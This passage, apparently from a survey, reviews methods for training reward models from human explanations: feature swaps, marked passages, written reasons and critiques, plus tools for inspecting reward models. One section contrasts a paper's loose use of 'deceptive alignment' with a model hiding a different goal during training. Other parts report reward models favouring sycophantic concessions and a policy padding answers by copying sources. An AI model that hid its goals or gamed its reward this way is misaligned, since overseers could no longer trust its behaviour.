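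The study has a more basic limit as a test of the pragmatic inference, which is that the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The researchers gave them a reward function, taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, and asked them to judge accordingly. Because the participants had the list of relevant features in front of them, the study can't show whether people mention everything that matters when the preference is their own.

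### Does silence mean that a feature is irrelevant?

People often leave out what seems obvious. Suppose an annotator compares an answer that is accurate and clear with one that is neither. Accuracy is worth 3 to her and clarity is worth 1, but she takes accuracy for granted and writes only that the first answer is clearer. The program swaps accuracy and adds a comparison in which a clear but false answer beats an accurate but unclear one. Her true margin for that pair is 1 − 3 = −2, so she would choose the clear but false answer only 12% of the time. Training on the two pairs still removes the weight on accuracy, just as it removed the weight on colour.

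The omission does no harm if both answers are accurate, because swapping equal values changes nothing. Peng and colleagues chose this cautious form of swapping over a broader one that would give unmentioned features any possible value. If nobody mentioned accuracy because both answers had it, the broader form would still add comparisons in which a false answer beats an accurate one.

Developers could treat an annotator's silence about a feature as weak evidence, instead of proof, that the feature doesn't matter. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, assume that an annotator knows what matters but that chance affects which evidence she highlights. Their program accounts for that chance when it infers what matters from her highlights. The same reasoning applies to named features. Suppose an annotator mentions a relevant feature 70% of the time and an irrelevant one 5% of the time.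 Her silence multiplies the odds that a feature matters by 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32, so a 50% chance falls to 24%. If the feature is so obvious that she would mention it only 10% of the time even when it matters, a 50% chance falls only to 49%. Developers would need to estimate these rates, which probably differ between features.

An annotator's silence about a feature can also be misleading when features interact. A traveller may not mind which airline she takes on a short flight but strongly prefer airline X to airline Y on a long one. A short flight is worth 5 to her on either airline, and a long one is worth 6 on X and 0 on Y. She picks a short flight on X over a long flight on Y and explains that it is shorter. Swapping the airlines adds a comparison that ranks a short flight on Y above a long flight on X, but she would prefer the long flight. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences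 don't break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any view on how bouncy, large or colourful a ball should be.

Features are also harder to swap in text. A program can exchange a mushroom's colour without changing anything else because the colour is one entry in a list, whereas an answer's tone depends on the same words as its content. To swap the tones of the two answers about antibiotics, someone would have to rewrite both, and this might change more than tone, for example by making the newly warm answer longer or less certain-sounding. Peng and colleagues concede that swapping may be difficult in text and give toxicity as an example.

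### Marking stretches of a robot's behaviour

An annotator can also explain a choice by marking the part of an output that decided it. She can mark a sentence even if she can't name what is wrong with it. But the mark alone doesn't show whether she objected to the sentence's tone, length or meaning.

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) combines named features with marked passages. People compare two clips of a robot and can write a reason for their choice. GPT-4 extracts the features mentioned in the reason, whether the person approved of the robot's behaviour on each, and whether the feature's value was high or low. A program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that value is highest or lowest. For "moved at a slower pace", GPT-4 identified approval of low speed, so the program would mark the slowest stretch as good.

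Training adds two terms to the comparison loss:

loss = comparison loss − α₁ × (reward on stretches marked good) + α₂ × (reward on stretches marked bad).

The constants α₁ and α₂ set how much the marks count. The published formulas have these two signs reversed, which contradicts the stated aim of rewarding the good stretches.

In two simulated robot tasks, a program made the comparisons, with a 10% error rate, and provided the reasons. Training with marks reached a higher reward from 200 comparisons than standard training did from 400. However, the marks were unusually informative. They showed when the robot ran fast in one task and how close its arm was to the target in the other, which is most of what those tasks reward.

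In one test, 40 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched a robot move past three people to reach a goal. Each worker made 20 comparisons, and half of the workers could also give reasons. The policy trained with reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained without them. Those who could give reasons did so for only 61% of their preferences. The researchers had told them to leave the box empty if they were unsure, and training then used the comparison alone.

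GPT-4 identified the same features as a human reader 86% of the time, but participants hadn't mentioned 11.5% of the features it reported. Its instructions described the robot's task, and most of its errors were consistent with that description. Holk and colleagues think such inferences can be useful, but the inferences also mean that some of the recorded reasons came from the developers' account of the goal rather than from the annotator.

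The features that developers list for GPT-4 also affect the robot's behavior. When the list included only features related to safety, the robot kept the control that holds it away from people at a stronger setting, while the policy trained on comparisons alone gradually weakened that control.

Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, has annotators mark the individual time steps that influenced their choice, without saying what was good or bad about them. The marks constrain the reward model's gradients, much as in the work of Ross and colleagues. For each step, the method measures how strongly small changes in the robot's state and action would change the reward. It then penalises any mismatch between this influence and the marks:

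loss = comparison loss + 0.25 × mismatch with the marks + 0.23 × total influence.

The last term favours reward models that depend on only a few steps, because human explanations usually mention only a few things.

A program, not people, did the annotation. It compared clips by their true reward and used another gradient-based method to derive the marks from a policy that had already learned the task. The marks were therefore similar in kind to the quantity the reward model had to match, and a person's marks might fit it less well.

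With 700 comparisons, the marks sped up learning on average for all three simulated robots, but the difference was conclusive for only one, a one-legged hopper. The marks also helped in several tests with simulated human failings, and Karalus reports that they never reduced performance. Comparisons alone were enough to learn these tasks, and training eventually reached the same reward with or without marks, so the marks saved time but didn't correct a lasting error.

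### Marking passages of text

An earlier method for language models used marked errors instead of overall comparisons. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable claims; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind.

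Two of these models are classifiers. One gives each part of a sentence +1 if it predicts no irrelevance and −1 otherwise, and the other does the same for factual errors in whole sentences. The third scores the completeness of the entire answer and learns from comparisons derived from the marks for missing information. The policy receives a weighted sum of the three rewards, each given at the end of the passage it concerns.

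The workers often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers. The completeness model predicted held-out comparisons with 70.9% accuracy, while a reward model trained on overall preferences predicted overall preferences with 57.2% accuracy. Asking about one quality at a time seems to have made the labels easier to learn.

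In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the policy trained on marks made fewer of both kinds of error that annotators had marked than one trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, evaluators preferred the policy trained on marks in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That is about 61 wins against 49, a gap that chance could easily produce.

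A separate experiment on toxic language shows the value of locating problems in the text more clearly, because both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector. The policy's toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 when the detector scored the text after every sentence, and to 0.130 when it scored only the finished text.

Splitting the reward by type of error can let a fault missing from the developers' list grow under optimisation, just as agreement grows when a reward model favours it. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words as the policy copied large parts of its source passages.

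*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark passages. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer, then quotes the passages that are good or bad according to the critique. Each token (a word or part of a word) receives +1 in a good passage, −1 in a bad one and 0 elsewhere. A smaller model learns to produce such critiques and marks. During reinforcement learning, its marks reward or penalise the policy token by token instead of entering a comparison loss.

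| Task and measure | One score per answer | Rewards for marked passages | Marks made without a prior critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Programming, average share of problems solved | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| General questions, AlpacaEval score | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Marked passages helped on all three tasks when GPT-4o first reasoned about the answer in writing. Without that step, they did worse than a single score on two of the three. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's knowledge, because the single-score method used labels that didn't come from GPT-4o. Human feedback on the summaries gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, so a strong language model wasn't essential for that task.

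The marks were less reliable than these results might suggest. On the general questions, GPT-4o agreed with only 46% of the smaller model's marks for bad tokens, and the smaller model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad. Human reviewers nevertheless approved 82% of the annotations they checked for these questions. The low agreement and the high approval rate can both be right, because accepting a mark that someone else has proposed is easier than choosing the same passage independently.

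The silence problem returns with marked passages, because each method must decide what to do with the parts that nobody marked.

| Method | Source of the marks | Treatment of unmarked parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | crowdworkers | free of error, with a reward of +1 |
| Holk and colleagues | people's reasons, interpreted by GPT-4; a program in simulations | left to the comparison loss |
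| Karalus | a program | should have little influence on the reward |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o; human feedback in one test | neutral, with a reward of 0 |

Treating unmarked text as correct is risky when annotators overlook errors. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. If developers trained a classifier on such marks, it would learn to give +1 to confident false claims. Wu and colleagues guarded against one source of this problem. They had told workers not to check irrelevant passages for factual errors, so they excluded sentences marked only as irrelevant from the factual model's training data.

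A neutral reward neither encourages nor discourages an error that annotators missed. Labelling more of the text doesn't easily fix this. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of labelled tokens in each summary from about 30% to about 70%, the ROUGE-L score fell from 0.291 to 0.196, almost exactly its level before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels were on function words, which had little to do with the summary's quality.

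## Explanations written in free text

A written reason such as "the ad never mentions the product" can describe a fault that no developer thought of in advance. A marked passage shows where a fault is but not what it is, and a named feature helps only if the developers put it on their list. Because a loss function needs numbers, researchers have turned the written reason into a direction inside the reward model, or trained a generative reward model to give the reasons that annotators gave.

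### Turning a reason into a direction

A language model can convert a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Hwang and colleagues, who devised the example of the red and blue boxes, use embeddings in a method called ReCouPLe. A fixed language model converts the description of the robot's task into a vector θ and the annotator's reason into a vector ψ. A second network, which is the only part they train, converts a clip of the robot's behaviour into a vector φ. The reward is

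reward = φ · θ.

The method then splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = ((φ · ψ) / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along.

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way, into r_along and r_rest. The first works out as

r_along = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / |ψ|²,

so it depends on where the clip lies along the reason and on how much the reason overlaps with the task description. A reason whose embedding is at right angles to the task's would contribute nothing to the reward, however good a reason it was.

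Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

1. The reason loss is the usual comparison loss, computed from r_along alone: −log σ(r_along(chosen) − r_along(rejected)). The stated reason therefore has to account for the choice.
2. The consistency loss stops r_rest from accounting for it. In the equality version, the loss is the squared difference in r_rest between the two clips. In the inequality version, it is −log σ(difference in r_along − difference in r_rest), plus the ordinary comparison loss on the whole reward.
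3. The ratio term penalises r_along if it makes up more than a set share of the reward, so that the network keeps some information about the task outside the stated reason.

If the chosen clip scores 2 points higher than the other, the ordinary comparison loss is 0.13 wherever those points come from, but the new terms depend on their source.

| Lead from the stated reason | Lead from everything else | Reason loss | Equality penalty | Inequality penalty, without the ordinary loss |
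| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 4 | 2.13 |

The equality version suits clips that differ in little except the stated reason. If the clips differ in several ways that matter, it penalises real differences in quality, because it treats whatever the annotator left out as irrelevant to the comparison. This is the silence problem again, and Hwang and colleagues recommend the inequality version for such clips.

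### Why several tasks must share the reason

The vector ψ is fixed, but the network learns where to place each clip along it, so the projection does not define "larger" for the network. If the larger cube is always red, the network can satisfy the reason loss and the consistency loss equally well by placing red cubes high along ψ or by placing large cubes there.

The main experiment used a second task to separate size from colour. A simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes in one task and place it in a bin in the other. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. Suppose a clip's position along the reason is a·size + c·colour. The margin is then proportional to a + c for picking and to a − c for placing, as in the original and swapped pairs of boxes. The same weights have to fit both tasks, and training removes the weight on colour.

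A reward model trained on both tasks without reasons can avoid this by rewarding red in one task and blue in the other, because each task description gives it a separate direction. The shared reason makes that harder but doesn't rule it out, since the clip also shows which task the robot is doing, and a flexible network could place red cubes high along ψ in one task and blue cubes in the other. Training with reasons on a single task would show how much ReCouPLe depends on the contrast between tasks, but the reported experiments don't include it.

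### Accuracy after the colours are swapped

A program made 1,000 comparisons per task. It always preferred the clip with the larger cube and gave the cube's larger size as the reason. Hwang and colleagues then tested the reward models on comparisons with the colours swapped. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Training | Picking | Placing |
| --- | --- | --- |
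| One task, no reasons | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Two tasks, reason as an extra score | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality version | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ReCouPLe, equality version | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The third row is an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method. It trains the network to place the chosen clip higher along the reason but leaves the rest of the reward free to respond to colour, and it gained almost nothing. In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of ReCouPLe. Without the consistency loss, average accuracy on the swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and removing the ratio term as well made no further difference. Both results indicate that most of the benefit comes from the rule that other differences should not affect the reward.

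ReCouPLe did not score highest on every task. After training on four tasks, the equality version scored 0.86 on pulling the larger cube, compared with 0.91 for training without reasons. The inequality version scored 0.60 on picking, compared with 0.71 without reasons.

The gains were larger when the reward model was given camera images instead of a list of sizes and colours. After the swap, the single-task model was right about picking only 17% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it had learned to reward the colour. The equality version scored 0.71 with two tasks and 0.96 with four.

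Two further tests on the original picking task used less annotation. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the equality version still scored 0.78. With 200 comparisons per task, each with a reason, the equality version scored 0.73, slightly more than the 0.69 that a two-task model reached from 2,000 comparisons without reasons.

All of these reasons are synthetic, and the main experiment uses one sentence repeatedly. Replacing it with 16 paraphrases per task, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy on picking from 0.82 to 0.87. In another simulator, Meta-World, the reward was a sum of known components. A program sampled the reason from a list of sentences about these components, and the more a component favoured the chosen clip, the more likely its sentence was to be sampled. On a task left out of training, accuracy was 0.66 for the equality version and 0.55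 without reasons.

Hwang and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation, where the program that wrote the reasons always had access to the true reward. A human annotator might write something vague or give a reason that wasn't her real one, and the paper lists unreliable reasons among the method's limitations.

### Comparing a model's reasons with an annotator's

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so developers can compare them directly with reasons people wrote. The main source of human reasons is HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which expert annotators compared pairs of answers and explained their judgements. It covers general conversation, programming, science and technical subjects, and several languages.

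Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use these explanations to measure rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that a reward model's own reasons match. They compute it in four steps:

1. GPT-5 rewrites the annotators' comments on a comparison as a list of separate points, which the researchers call atomic reasons. They keep comparisons with three to seven points.
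2. The reward model lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Every model gives the same number of reasons, for instance five.
3. Another language model pairs the two lists. It scores each pair from 0 (the point is missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully matched), and no reason may be used twice, so one broad remark can't count as several matches.
4. The total score divided by the number of human reasons is the consistency for that comparison. The reported figure is the average over all comparisons.

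In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips that included the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The reasons from o3 matched three of the four points, a score of 75%. The reasons from o3-mini were B's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters, and they matched none.

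The human list is the standard here even where it is questionable. For example, the user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, so a model that reasonably assumed words would lose a point.

GPT-5 also removes part of what the annotators wrote. It is instructed to keep concrete faults and drop vague, subjective or conflicting remarks. In another comparison, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, and GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous. The filtering makes the lists easier to match, but it leaves little in them about taste and hides disagreement between annotators. A high score on them shows that a model finds the faults people pointed out, but is weaker evidence that it shares their priorities.

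Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models on 1,000 comparisons. The best, which included GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Rationale consistency was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3, although the two chose the annotators' preferred answer about equally often.

Two different matching models gave nearly identical scores (R² = 0.98). The ranking of the scored models was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from other annotators.

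### What the study means by deceptive alignment

Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide a different goal. Their experiments don't test for hidden goals or an intention to deceive.

Rationale consistency counts how many of the annotators' reasons a model repeats, so a low score cannot establish even that the model had the "wrong reasons". A model that finds four real faults the annotators overlooked, but none of the ones they listed, scores zero. The measure also covers only the reasons the model writes, which may not be what produced its verdict. The o3-mini example is persuasive because the researchers checked the content of its reasons and found that it had accepted B's claim about length without counting.

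### Rewarding the reason and the verdict together

Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons for training. For each comparison, the generative reward model writes eight judgements, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is a product:

score = reason score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the annotators' and 0 otherwise. The reason score is the average precision of the model's list of reasons, a measure borrowed from search engines. At each position where the model's reason matches a human one, the measure takes the share of reasons up to that point that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons and matches at positions 1, 3 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.60. With matches at positions 3, 4 and 5, it falls to 0.36, so the model scores higher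 when it lists the matching reasons first.

The two scores are multiplied, so a correct verdict with no matching reason scores zero. When the researchers used the reason score alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

They trained two models this way and compared each with a version trained on verdicts alone. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, and JudgeBench, which tests difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

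| Model | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | reasons and verdicts | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | reasons and verdicts | 87.1% | 82.0% |

As with the boxes, both versions of the reward model matched the annotators' verdicts about equally often during training but behaved differently outside the training data.

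Rationale consistency did separate them. It started at 0.25, fell to 0.21 when the researchers trained on verdicts alone, and rose to 0.37 when they included reasons. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in judgements on individual criteria when they rewarded only the verdict. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25 with reasons but fell to 0.17 without them, so the human reasons mostly prevented a decline.

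Training also changed the content of the model's reasons. Before training, 18% of them praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this share to 62%, while training with reasons cut it to 0.05%. Part of this drop follows from the method, because GPT-5 had kept only faults in the human lists, so a reason that only praised an answer could rarely match any of them.

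The researchers also trained a policy against each version of the larger reward model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy trained against the reward model that had learned from reasons scored 69.1%, and the other scored 62.0%. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Extending a small number of critiques

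Most preference datasets contain choices without reasons, and having annotators write critiques is expensive. Two methods are designed to apply what a model learns from a small number of critiques to comparisons that have none.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026) presents a method called RM-NLHF. The researchers first looked for a reliable way to tell sound critiques from flawed ones. They labelled 49 critiques themselves and had language models classify the same critiques, either directly or by comparing each one's core points with those in the human critique of the same pair.

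| Language model used as checker | Correct when judging the critique directly | Correct when comparing it with the human critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The human critique helped every checker substantially. The sample is tiny and stronger models are now available, but the result suggests that the annotators noticed things the checkers missed on their own.

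RM-NLHF measures the overlap of core points with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that match (precision) with the share of human points that it found (recall). A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus λ if F1 is above 0.5. The researchers first tried recall alone, but the model learned to write far too many criticisms because each one added a chance of a match. Under F1, the model later began to repeat the same criticism, so they told the checker to look for repetition. Average precision, which Wang and colleagues use, carries some of the same risk, because adding a reason at the end of the list can never lower the score.

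For comparisons without a human critique, RM-NLHF trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the score a critique would have received. MetaRM learns from the HelpSteer3 comparisons and keeps learning while the reward model trains, since it otherwise becomes less accurate as the critiques change. The researchers also tried a simpler mixture that applied the bonus to comparisons with human critiques and scored the rest on the verdict alone. This did worse than ignoring the critiques, which they attribute to conflicting signals.

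With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, removing the bonus lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The advantage was clearer when the researchers used the reward model to choose among computer programs. The policy's programs passed 77% of the tasks without selection. Choosing the best of eight raised this to 86% with RM-NLHF and lowered it to 75% with the reward model trained on verdicts alone.

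Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single score wastes most of what a critique contains. Their method first writes a rubric for each comparison, a list of key points that a good critique should cover. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, derives the first rubrics from human critiques, and a smaller model learns from these to write rubrics for new comparisons. A verifier then labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of each,

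critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches three of five key points scores 6/8 = 0.75 if it leaves out the other two and 6/10 = 0.60 if it gets them wrong. The reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus λ times this score.

The labels also help when every sampled judgement of a comparison reaches the wrong verdict. All the scores are then zero, so the reward model learns nothing from that comparison. EnGRICH picks one of the failed judgements and has the reward model try again, given the rubric and the labels but not the annotator's choice. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the failed one.

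The rubric writer also continues to be trained. On comparisons with a human critique, it scores higher if its rubric ranks the reward model's critiques as the human-derived rubric does. On comparisons without one, it scores higher if its rubric ranks critiques that reached the annotator's verdict above those that did not.

The next table compares the three scoring rules on one example, with λ = 1. The annotators gave four reasons and the reward model gave five. The model left out any human reason it didn't match. For EnGRICH, the four human reasons serve as the rubric.

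| Judgement | Wang and colleagues | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong verdict, three matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right verdict, no matches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict, matches at positions 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Right verdict, matches at positions 1, 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.86 |

In the first row, "wrong" means different from the recorded choice. All three methods give no credit to a judgement that disagrees with the annotators, however good its reasons. If the annotators preferred an answer that agreed with a user's false belief, a critique that identified the falsehood and favoured the correction would score zero. Written reasons used in this way help a reward model learn why annotators chose as they did, but they can't correct a mistaken choice.

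### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues trained two small language models with each method. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 without critiques. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
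| Reasons and verdicts, as in Wang and colleagues | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The two earlier methods did about as well as training on verdicts alone, though their own papers report much larger gains. The test put Wang and colleagues' reward at a disadvantage, because it needs a human critique for every comparison and so could use only the 12,000 that had one. It still gained about as much from those as verdict-only training did from all 60,000. Li and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, on different models from those in the original papers, and had more reason to tune their own method. The size of the benefit from human critiques remains uncertain until someone else repeats the test.

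The parts of EnGRICH contributed unequally. The table gives Gemma3-12B's average accuracy after the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 70.3% |
| No second attempt after failed judgements | 69.3% |
| No score for the critique | 68.2% |
| No critique scores or second attempts on comparisons without human critiques | 67.4% |
| Rubric writer stops learning after the human critiques | 66.7% |

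When the rubric writer had only its initial training on human critiques, the method did slightly worse than training on verdicts alone. The gain depends on further training, much of it on comparisons for which people gave only a choice. Human critiques still matter, since accuracy and critique quality both rose as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000.

A policy trained against the EnGRICH reward model also did best of those compared. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, it scored 87.1%, up from 84.8% before training, while a policy trained against the verdict-only reward model scored 83.7%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it scored 21.4%, up from 15.2%, while the verdict-only policy scored 19.2%.

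### Reasons written by machines

Developers could avoid the cost of human critiques by having a language model explain each choice. In 2024, researchers working on data-centric preference learning added machine-written rationales to existing comparisons and reported that models then learned more from the same number of choices. *TEXT2GRAD* also uses critiques written by GPT-4o, but it uses them to train the policy directly.

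A reason of this kind can help a model learn, but unlike a reason the annotator writes herself, it adds no evidence about what she wanted. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the annotator who picked the large red box wanted a large box or a red one. She would write "it is larger" 90% of the time if she wanted a large box, and 10% of the time if she wanted a red one. If she writes it, the developer's probability that she wanted a large box should rise from 50% to 90%.

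Now suppose that a language model writes the sentence and is given only the two boxes and her choice. Both kinds of annotator made the same choice, so the model gets the same input for both and writes "it is larger" equally often, which leaves the probability at 50%. The sentence may still be a good guess, because the model's training data reflects that people who store toys need room. But the developer could have used this general knowledge about people before anyone compared any boxes.

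Machine-written reasons can help because they carry this general knowledge. They direct a reward model towards features that usually matter, and they transfer what a large model has learned to a smaller one. The risk is greatest when the annotator was wrong. Asked to explain a vote for the warm answer about antibiotics, a language model might write that the answer is more reassuring. If the annotator voted for it because she believed that antibiotics cure colds, the explanation records her factual mistake as a preference for comfort, and nobody reading the data could detect the mistake.

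Wang and colleagues doubt that language models can yet replace annotators for this task, since even the best ones they tested matched only about 40% of the human reasons. Their own lists are not purely human, because GPT-5 may add details from the answers to make an annotator's vague remark concrete, though it is not allowed to add criticisms that the annotators didn't make.

The methods that extend human critiques fall in between. On a comparison without a critique, MetaRM estimates how well a new critique matches the reasons HelpSteer3's annotators would have given. The people who actually made the choice may have been crowdworkers with different instructions and priorities, and MetaRM has no access to their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* acknowledges that critiques from HelpSteer3 may transfer poorly to groups with different regional or cultural preferences.

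EnGRICH's rubrics have a further weakness on these comparisons, because the rubric writer scores higher when its rubrics favour critiques that reach the recorded verdict. If annotators consistently preferred answers that agreed with the user, a rubric that listed support for the user as a key point would score well. The reward model would then learn both the annotators' error and a written justification for it.

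## Correcting a reward model after inspecting what it has learned

Annotators can also say what is wrong with a reward model after training. Suppose a developer recolours a box and finds that the model gives it a higher reward when it is red. An annotator can object to this even if she has never compared a large blue box with a small red one. Her objection applies to every future pair of boxes, not just to a single pair as a choice would.

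The correction takes four steps, which developers can repeat:

1. Expose the reward model's behaviour by finding a property of outputs that changes the reward.
2. Ask a person whether that property should matter.
3. If it shouldn't, revise the reward model by adding, relabelling or unlearning comparisons.
4. Test whether the fault has gone and whether the reward model still judges other outputs correctly.

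*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes a correction loop for agents that infer a reward from observed behaviour. The agent explains the reward it has inferred, and if someone rejects the explanation, the agent uses that feedback to improve the reward.

A related workshop paper by Mahmud and colleagues describes a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian with two dogs. If everyone the driver stopped for in the training data was walking a dog, the car may have learned to stop for either people or dogs, and its driving won't show which until it meets someone without a dog. An explanation that mentions only dogs would reveal the fault sooner. Mahmud and colleagues compared several types of explanation and report that the approach worked in five domains. Karalus points out that the approach requires features that people can understand.

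### Editing an answer to see whether its score changes

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain another model's scores. The explainer takes a prompt and two answers and generates short descriptions of why one answer scored higher, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

A second language model then tests each description by adding the property to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passes if the first edit raises the answer's score and the second lowers it. The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate descriptions by GPT-4o, then trained it to favour descriptions that passed over ones that didn't.

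The table shows the pass rates for one reward model on 300 new pairs of answers.

| Source of the descriptions | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, before learning from edits | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer, after learning from edits | 65% | 59% | 48% |

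Learning from the edits helped considerably, but about half of the descriptions still failed. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small.

An edit can change more than the property it is meant to test. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the description was that the better answer responded directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original answer had contradicted itself about whether cattle have wings, so the edit made it clearer and more accurate as well as more direct. The reverse edit, moving the conclusion of a good answer to the end, was a cleaner test and lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

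The researchers looked for biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B using 50 pairs it had scored. They kept a description only if it passed both edits and came from a pair where the model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining descriptions into six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, covering more than the user asked about, sounding decisive, and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

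### Comparing two courses of action

For a robot or a game character, the reward may depend on a sequence of actions. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore presents two short sequences that start from the same situation, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

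A search algorithm picks the contrasts using six criteria, including how much the two rewards differ, how similar the sequences are, and whether a trained policy would plausibly behave that way.

The researchers tested this in a simulated burning building, where a player rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network took the place of the human viewer. It learned from 800 contrasts, with each sequence described by 46 features, and then predicted the rewards of new sequences. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, accounting for no more than 36% of the variation. The network learned much less from randomly chosen contrasts.

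People might learn more or less than the network did. Wehner and colleagues note that a person can reason about only a few features at once. They tested only one reward function in one environment.

### Features inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on part of HH-RLHF. It extracts 32,000 features from each of six layers, estimates how much each feature affects the reward, and then switches off the 300 that seem most important, one at a time.

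Features for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the reward, while features for "Thank you. No problem!" and for conceding that the user was right raised it. Adding such a concession to a correct answer about a simple fact raised its score, even though the user had not disputed anything. Switching off three of the features behind this effect reversed only part of the increase, and the rest remained unexplained.

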